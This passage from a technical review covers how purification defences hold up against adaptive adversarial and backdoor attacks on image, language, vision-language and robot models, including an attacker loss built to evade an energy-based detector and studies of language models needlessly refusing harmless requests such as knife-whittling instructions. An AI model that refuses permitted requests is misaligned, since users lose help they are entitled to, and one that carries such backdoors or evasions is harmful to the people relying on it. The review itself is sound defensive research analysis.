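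One way to separate the two effects is to give the attacker the random numbers that the purifier will use. The attack then has to work for only one noise draw instead of averaging over many. Liu and colleagues ran this test in 2025, and Hoang and colleagues reproduce the results. Under this attack, a diffusion purifier with random reverse steps had 16.8% accuracy and one with deterministic reverse steps had 4.98%, although both had clean accuracy above 85%. Further training for robustness raised the deterministic purifier's accuracy under attack to 39.16% but barely changed that of the random one.

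Most of the protection in these purifiers therefore came from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. That still helps in practice, because an attacker normally can't know the random numbers in advance. Hoang and colleagues accept that this test may be unrealistic, but value it because it gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy.

Randomness in a defence can also make an attack look more successful than it is. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a nine-step diffusion purifier after 100 PGD steps. It also notes that the purifier's variability can produce wrong labels on pictures that are otherwise classified correctly. An evaluator who counts any wrong label as a successful attack will therefore overstate the attack's effect. If a purifier makes random errors on 2% of runs, only 13% of pictures will get through 100 runs without an error, even with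 no attack.

That attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors. An earlier attempt in the same paper used gradients from a low-compute network trained to imitate the purifier, but it did no better than random noise.

In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) add a second diffusion path, partly to slow down adaptive attacks. They also train DISCO to push images past the clean original, farther from the classifier's decision boundary, which raised its accuracy under BPDA from 47.37% to as much as 59.94%. That gain is weak evidence of robustness, because the original DISCO's accuracy fell from 47.18% to zero when Lee and Kim attacked it using direct gradients.

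Protection that relies on attacks needing large computing resources also weakens as attacks improve. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes how to compute exact gradients through both diffusion purifiers and Langevin chains, using memory that does not grow with the number of steps. This removes the main reason for using the adjoint method or a surrogate. The attacker still has to average over random runs.

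### Where accuracy stands in 2026

PurSAMERE, the method of Hoang and colleagues, avoids the problem of randomness by using the same noise draws every time. It searches within a fixed distance of the input for a picture that a denoiser would change very little. The attacker in their tests knows the noise draws but uses BPDA. Results on CIFAR-10 depend strongly on the size of the search region:

| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the purifier | Accuracy under BPDA, 20 steps |
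|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

With 200 steps and the largest radius, accuracy was 67.9% on a sample of 1,000 pictures. Hoang and colleagues compare this with 42.2% for DiffPure and 37.65% for Yoon and colleagues' purifier, using figures from a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues.

The comparison is probably biased towards PurSAMERE. The table describes the attack on its rivals as BPDA, but *AMRM-Pure* (2026) says that Li and colleagues used exact gradients. The rivals' scores fit that description, because the same two purifiers scored 81.45% and 66.91% under BPDA in the 2023 re-evaluation, and 46.84% and 33.48% under better gradients. If all three were compared under BPDA, PurSAMERE would be about level with Yoon and colleagues' purifier and well below DiffPure, though its attacker also had the advantage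 of knowing the noise.

Hoang and colleagues chose BPDA because the purifier's repeated optimisation and clipping make it hard to differentiate. Their main experiments include neither a full-gradient attack nor a query-based one. A query-based attack would be especially informative because PurSAMERE always gives the same output for the same picture. An earlier purifier with this property, the noise-free version of Yoon and colleagues' method, scored 76.87% under BPDA and 47.6% under a query-based attack.

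Researchers have otherwise moved toward the stronger tests. *AMRM-Pure* uses 200 PGD steps, averages over 20 runs and computes exact gradients, because AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues, who reported record accuracy on ImageNet with their amplified-noise purifier, also average over 20 runs, but they use the adjoint method where they cannot compute full gradients. The results they obtain that way may therefore be too high.

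The best-supported figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are around 50%. Lee and Kim's purifier reached 55.82%, and the best purifier in Li and colleagues' comparison reached 47.7%. PurSAMERE's 67.9% would be a clear improvement if it held under a full-gradient attack.

### CLIPure under new tests

Purifying a latent instead of a picture still requires these tests, as CLIPure shows. Its worst corrected results are below 4% for both variants. The simpler variant only adds a multiple of one fixed text vector to the latent, so most of the shift that an attack causes remains.

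There seem to be few independent tests of CLIPure. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which proposes a competing purifier, compares against CLIPure on CIFAR-10 and lists no accuracy below 83% for it. The paper's tests include PGD with EOT, AutoAttack and BPDA. These figures are hard to reconcile with the corrected results, and the comparison may have reused code with the same error. They should not count as independent confirmation that CLIPure is robust.

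### Corrupting the references of a conditional purifier

The Platonic defence has a different weak point, since it depends on reference encoders that the attacker has not corrupted. Chen and colleagues tested this dependence with an attacker who knows about the defence and has access to the references. They used four references (DINOv2, SigLIP2, the generative encoder AIMv2, and VLM2Vec, which takes latents from a language model with vision) and corrupted every possible combination of them.

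| Corrupted references | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Any one except SigLIP2 | 58.9–59.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Any two except SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8% | 0.0–0.5% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 4.1–7.3% | 46.2–78.2% |
| All three except SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 0.3–0.4% | 67.9–96.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

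Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence usually tolerates one corrupted reference, which is true of three of the four, but an attacker would choose the fourth, SigLIP2. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone did slightly more damage than corrupting the other three together, so the purifier does not work like a majority vote. It evidently learned to rely most on SigLIP2, and nothing in its training would discourage that because all the references were reliable on clean data.

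The main experiments used only two references, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, so one corrupted encoder would supply half of the evidence, a case the test does not include. With four references, poisoned accuracy was 4.1% when both DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were corrupted.

Corrupting a reference may be difficult in practice, because the attacker would have to tamper with a widely used public encoder or replace the copy that the defender downloads. Chen and colleagues say that an attack that corrupts three or four references is largely outside their defence's threat model.

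### Attacks optimised against the conditional energy

The references' weights are public, so an attacker could compute a perturbation that misleads both the source encoder and the references, without tampering with the references. The same approach could produce a sticker that acts as a backdoor trigger for the source encoder and as an adversarial pattern for the references. The adversarial attacks that Chen and colleagues report targeted only the source encoder, so they do not test either case.

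An attacker who trains the source encoder could also include the energy in its training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\,E\big(s(x_{\text{trig}}),\,r(x_{\text{trig}})\big).$$

The first term makes triggered pictures $x_{\text{trig}}$ produce the attacker's label, and the second keeps their source latents $s$ as compatible as possible with the references' latents $r$. None of the nine backdoor attacks in the main experiments, including DRUPE, optimises this energy.

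The one-dimensional stop-sign example suggests that such an attack could beat the detector more easily than the purifier. With the conditional energy $\tfrac12(s+3)^2$ and the classifier's boundary at −1.5, a latent just past the boundary has an energy of about 1.1. That is not unusual for a clean picture, so the detector would probably miss it. The purifier would move it back toward −3 and correct the label.

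The attacker could exaggerate the shift so that it survives purification. If the purifier keeps a tenth of the distance from −3, a latent at 13 ends up at −1.4, on the wrong side of the boundary. Its energy before purification is 128, so an ideal detector would catch it easily. But the detector in the Platonic defence compares the directions of learned tokens, and may respond less to a latent that is only too long. Limiting the length of latents would be a simple precaution.

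Chen and colleagues do not report an attack that optimises a trigger or perturbation through the energy or the purifier. Full gradients should take much less compute here than for a diffusion model of pixels, since the purifier processes only one token per encoder and its default solver adds no random noise between steps.

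## Does the method carry over to language, vision-language and robot models?

The method carries over only in part. Researchers have moved a language model's latents down a learned energy, but they did so to correct the model's own refusals, not to undo an attack. Others have trained denoisers on language-model latents to clean up after deliberate edits. Three recent backdoor defences for vision-language and robot models locate the trigger and remove it, without following a gradient.

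A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state or activation, and these vectors are the latents a defender can edit. A language model with 32 layers has 32 latents per token, compared with one per picture for an image encoder. Editing one token's latents can also affect all the text that follows.

### Steering a model away from needless refusals

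Safety training can make a model refuse requests that only sound dangerous. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, give the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife from a piece of wood and gets a refusal to explain how to make weapons. Their method, Energy Landscape Steering, leaves the model's weights alone and has three stages:

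1. The model answers 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from a set of medical safety questions. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Latents from helpful answers to harmless prompts and from refusals of harmful prompts count as good. Latents from needless refusals and from answers to harmful prompts count as bad.
2. For every layer, a small network learns an energy that is low for good latents and high for bad ones. The defender keeps the networks that separate the two groups best on held-out data, 15 of them for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
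3. While the model writes, the latent in each chosen layer moves down that layer's energy, $h'=h-\eta\nabla E(h)$, before the model picks the next token.

The training is contrastive, like the noise-contrastive method described earlier. For one good latent $h^+$ and $N$ bad latents $h_i^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau}}{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-E(h_i^-)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

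If there is one bad latent and it has the same energy as the good one, the fraction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the good latent's energy is 0.3 lower, the fraction rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05.

The paper describes one gradient step per token, but its listed settings are three steps for Llama-3.1-8B and twelve for Llama-2-7B. Some of the training labels also look doubtful. The paper's example of a harmless training prompt is a request for techniques to break into a network and extract patients' private health information. If many labels were like this one, the energy would learn to treat some justified refusals as bad.

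### Fewer refusals with little loss of safety

Jiang and colleagues measured compliance, the share of prompts that a model answers. Compliance should be high on harmless prompts and low on harmful ones. ORB-H and XSTest contain harmless prompts that look alarming, while JailbreakBench and HarmBench contain harmful ones. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, steered |
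|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-H, compliance | 57.3% | 82.6% | 14.8% | 78.4% |
| XSTest, compliance | 85.2% | 97.6% | 13.6% | 72.0% |
| JailbreakBench, compliance | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| HarmBench, compliance | 10.7% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 68.1% | 68.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

In the table, safety fell only on Llama-2, which complied with about 13 of 512 HarmBench prompts (2.5%) instead of 8 (1.6%). Four other steering methods did worse on that model, with compliance between 5.3% and 7.8%.

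On Llama-3.1, the closest of these rival methods, AdaSteer, reached 81.1% compliance on ORB-H, about four prompts out of 264 behind the energy method. But it raised compliance on JailbreakBench to 13.0% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 66.0%. The energy method's advantage is therefore mostly that it has smaller side effects, and these depend on the training data. When the team trained the energy on a different set of prompts, ORB-H compliance rose slightly further, to 83.7%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 66.7%.

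The compliance measure and the training labels both rely on a list of refusal phrases, so both count an evasive answer as compliance if it contains none of them. The energy may have learned in part to avoid those phrases. *EGLOCE* had a similar problem, since CLIP supplied both its energy and one of its scores. The printed examples show a real change, with a step-by-step guide to whittling in place of the refusal, but they are only a few selected cases.

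Results on prompts written to get around safety training were uneven. Attack success on Llama-3.1 fell from 67.5% to 20.7% on one set of these prompts and from 65.4% to 28.9% on adversarial versions of HarmBench prompts, but only from 22.3% to 21.9% on a third set.

The team also ran two tests in which the attacker works toward a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. The first tried ten three-turn attack plans for each of 50 harmful behaviours, and the attacks succeeded less often with steering than with any of the alternatives. The second used 60 dialogues, and GPT-4o mini scored how well the model recognised unsafe content. These attacks resemble real conversations more closely than single prompts do, but in neither test did the attacker optimise prompts against the energy networks, so the attacks are not adaptive in the earlier sense.

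Steering raised the average time per prompt only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds, and did not change peak memory. These times also depend on the length of the answers, which may be why a plain system prompt took 1.70 seconds even though it requires no gradients.

### An energy that separates instead of describing

A purification energy describes clean data. The energy in Energy Landscape Steering only separates two labelled groups, and the difference affects where descent leads. With enough data and a flexible network, the contrastive loss is smallest when

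$$-\frac{E(h)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(h)}{p_{\text{bad}}(h)}+\text{constant}.$$

The energy therefore measures how much more common a latent is among good answers than among bad ones. A latent that is rare in both groups can still have a very low energy. Jiang and colleagues interpret $e^{-E/\tau}$ as proportional to the density of good latents, which would be correct only if bad latents were spread evenly over the whole space.

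Suppose latents are single numbers and both groups are Gaussian with variance 1, with the good latents centred on −1 and the bad ones on 1. The log-ratio is then $-2h$, so $E/\tau$ is $2h$ plus a constant. Descent moves a bad latent from 1 toward −1, as intended, but the slope is still 2 at −1, so further steps move it past −1. The energy is lower at −10 than at −1, although the model almost never produces a latent at −10.

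In this example, each step also moves a good latent as far as a bad one. The team expects latents in good regions to move very little, and the unchanged MMLU scores suggest that steering does little harm to ordinary text. But the loss does not guarantee that good latents move little, and neither does the paper's proof that descent ends at a good latent, because the proof assumes that the energy's local minima are the good latents. The latent stays close to its usual region because descent takes only a few short steps, so the stopping time matters here too.

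The more common kind of steering adds a fixed vector to the latents. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the result is almost surely a latent that no prompt could produce. A model with a limited input length accepts only finitely many prompts, so the latents they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted latent will almost surely match none of them. Even if someone picks the vector to make one token's latent match that of another prompt, the next token's latent almost surely will not.

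The theorem covers added vectors, but the counting argument probably applies to most energy steps too. The result is less alarming than it sounds because it concerns exact matches. Moving a latent by a billionth would normally take it out of the set of reachable points without changing the model's text. Purification needs the edited latent to lie in a region where the later layers still work normally, and a model of the latents' density can help check that.

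### Returning edited latents to their usual region

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such a model, which they call a Generative Latent Prior. It is a diffusion model that learned from one billion latents, taken from a middle layer of a Llama model as it read web pages. The training needs no labels for good or bad behaviour. The network receives a mixture of a latent $z_0$ and noise $\varepsilon$,

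$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon,$$

and learns to predict $\varepsilon-z_0$. Subtracting $t$ times this prediction from $z_t$ gives an estimate of the original latent, so the network is a denoiser in a slightly different form.

The repair works like DiffPure, but on latents. After someone steers the model by adding a vector, the method rescales the edited latent, mixes it half and half with noise, and removes the noise in 20 steps.

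The repair helped most when the steering was strong. In one example, a vector for scientific testing methods made the model keep repeating a single phrase, but after the repair it wrote a readable sentence on the topic. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when steering toward positive sentiment, 500 randomly chosen concepts and three personality traits. Another language model scored the text, and at equal fluency, the repaired text showed more of the intended concept.

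The denoiser also changes latents that need no repair. Passing ordinary latents through it raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.051. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rebuilds each latent from a small number of learned directions, raised the loss by 0.198.

This density model can measure whether a latent is typical, but not whether it will lead to acceptable text. When steering toward personality traits, one of which was "evil", the denoiser allowed a strength of 3.0 instead of 2.0 at the same fluency score, and the text expressed the persona more strongly. Such a repair would presumably not remove a backdoor that shifts a latent into an ordinary region, just as descent leaves the stickered stop sign's latent at the energy minimum for speed-limit signs.

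Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising loss might reveal unusual latents, but they did not test this on attacks. Their model treats each token separately, without other information about the prompt. They propose conditioning it on the latent from before the edit, which would preserve more detail. That would work for deliberate steering, where a clean version exists, but a backdoor defender doesn't have one. *UniSteer* (2026) also applies flow matching, the Generative Latent Prior's training method, to a language model's latents, and uses text to guide the steering.

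The two kinds of energy could complement each other. The contrastive energy gives a direction toward wanted behaviour, and a density model could keep the latent from moving too far out of distribution. *EGLOCE* similarly pairs a repelling energy with a retaining one. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tried combining the two.

### Removing image tokens from a vision-language model

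A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder and adapter turn a picture into a grid of image tokens, which a language model processes together with the user's text. An attacker who fine-tunes the adapter can make the model output a fixed reply whenever the picture contains a trigger.

Two defences look for the trigger in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a trigger pulls attention away from the user's text and toward the image tokens that carry the trigger. Distorting the pixels barely weakened the backdoor in LLaVA, a widely used open model, but spreading attention evenly over all image tokens disabled it, even with the trigger still in the picture.

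Their defence, CleanSight, measures the ratio of image attention to text attention in several middle layers and collects the ratios in a vector $s$. It compares them with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same ratios on clean pictures:

$$d(s)=\left\|\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\|.$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, CleanSight blocks the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. About 1% of clean inputs also exceed the threshold. Half the square of $d$ is the energy of a Gaussian with independent components, so the detector uses a simple energy. The repair removes tokens rather than descending that energy's gradient.

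*PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, repairs every input without using a detector. In each layer, it groups the image tokens by how much attention they receive and marks the group that receives the most. It keeps only the marks that are on or next to a token marked in the deeper half of the model, then sets the tokens that are still marked to zero and runs the model again. The trigger in the tests was a black square one-sixteenth as wide as the picture.

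| Model | Question set | Attack success, before | Attack success, PurMM | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, PurMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | ScienceQA | 99.55% | 0.84% | 87.26% | 84.63% |
| LLaVA | IconQA | 84.40% | 4.04% | 82.30% | 80.07% |
| InternVL | ScienceQA | 97.47% | 8.53% | 97.92% | 90.33% |
| InternVL | IconQA | 93.07% | 31.52% | 97.21% | 93.94% |

On LLaVA with ScienceQA, PurMM raised poisoned accuracy from 0.35% to 83.94%, almost as high as clean accuracy. DiffPure and ZIP, which purify the pixels, reached only 17.75% and 23.15%. PurMM recovers this much because a small trigger affects only a few tokens, and the others still encode the rest of the picture. When an encoder compresses the whole picture into one latent, no part of the latent is left intact for the defender to keep.

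The team also tested pictures with two or three copies of the trigger, meant to spread the attention more thinly, and attack success stayed below 4%. These tests do not cover a stronger attacker who trains the model to keep its attention normal when the trigger is present.

### Test-time removal against a single weight repair

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues compared PurMM and CleanSight with their own method, OrthoPurify, which removes suspicious directions from the model's weights. All three reduced the success rate of a simple patch attack to zero. TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption, still succeeded 50.0% of the time with PurMM and 11.7% with CleanSight, but never with OrthoPurify.

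The comparison covers only two attacks and was run by the developers of the winning method. But several of them also worked on CleanSight, so they had little reason to run CleanSight badly. TrojVLM leaves most of the caption intact, and Yang and colleagues argue that this makes its effect harder to detect in a single query.

Because OrthoPurify runs only once, it takes less total time than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68, so PurMM adds about four times as much time per query as CleanSight. The repair used 64 clean samples in the main experiments, but as few as eight were enough to stop the attack in further tests.

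Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the repair and penalises weight changes that benign fine-tuning would not make. With a lower detection threshold than usual, OrthoPurify still reduced attack success to zero. When the penalty was very strong, the backdoor failed without any defence.

The method also worked on a backdoored CLIP image classifier, where it cut attack success on ImageNet from 95.29% to zero with no loss of accuracy. It is therefore a direct alternative to latent purification when the defender has the trustworthy earlier weights the method requires.

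### Painting over triggers in a robot's view

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. A backdoor in such a model can ruin a long series of movements before anyone notices. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends these models against two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE, the latter of which survives further fine-tuning on clean data.

TrustVLA first measures how uncertain the model is about each image token in each layer. It passes the token's latent through the model's output layer, which gives a score for each of the $V$ entries in the vocabulary. With $A$ as the sum of the exponentials of these scores, the uncertainty is

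$$u=\frac{V}{A+2V}.$$

On a normal picture, $u$ varies from region to region. A trigger makes it nearly uniform in the later layers and unusually uneven in the first. TrustVLA combines several such signs into one score $R$ and flags a picture if $R$ exceeds a threshold chosen from clean runs.

To find the cause, TrustVLA then picks candidate regions from the image tokens that gain attention in the deeper layers. Each region covers at most 16 tokens, or about 6% of the picture. TrustVLA masks one region at a time and recomputes $R$. If masking a region brings $R$ back into the clean range, the system paints over that region to match its surroundings and lets the robot continue. If no region does, it reports a failure.

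This defence is closer to energy-based purification than the two attention methods are. Its score works like an energy calibrated on clean data, and the defence changes the input until the score falls back into the clean range, which provides a natural stopping rule. But it searches over a limited set of masks instead of following a gradient, so most of the picture stays exactly as it was.

In simulation, both backdoors made the robot fail every task when the trigger was visible, and neither JPEG compression nor added noise helped. With TrustVLA, success on four sets of tasks ranged from 84.0% to 97.6% under BadVLA and from 86.6% to 97.4% under INFUSE. Without a trigger, success ranged from 92.4% to 99.0%. The detector raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs and missed 11 of 4,000 triggered ones, so most of the remaining failures come from the repair.

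The defence worked less well on another robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$. With the defence applied and the trigger visible, the success rate was between 82.2% and 90.8% on three sets of tasks but only 60.6% on the fourth, where the backdoored model had a success rate of 79.8% without a trigger.

Fu and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm running $\pi_{0.5}$, with a purple block as the trigger and 30 attempts per condition. In a task with strawberries, the backdoored model succeeded 17 times without the trigger, once with it, and 15 times with the trigger and TrustVLA. In a block-stacking task, the counts were 28, 1 and 24. With so few attempts, the true success rate with the trigger and TrustVLA on the strawberry task could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

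TrustVLA works only if it has access to the model's latents and the trigger fits in a small region. A colour filter over the whole view does not. If the trigger is an object the robot has to handle, painting over it removes part of the task. The team does not claim to handle these cases, or attackers who train the model to keep $R$ normal.
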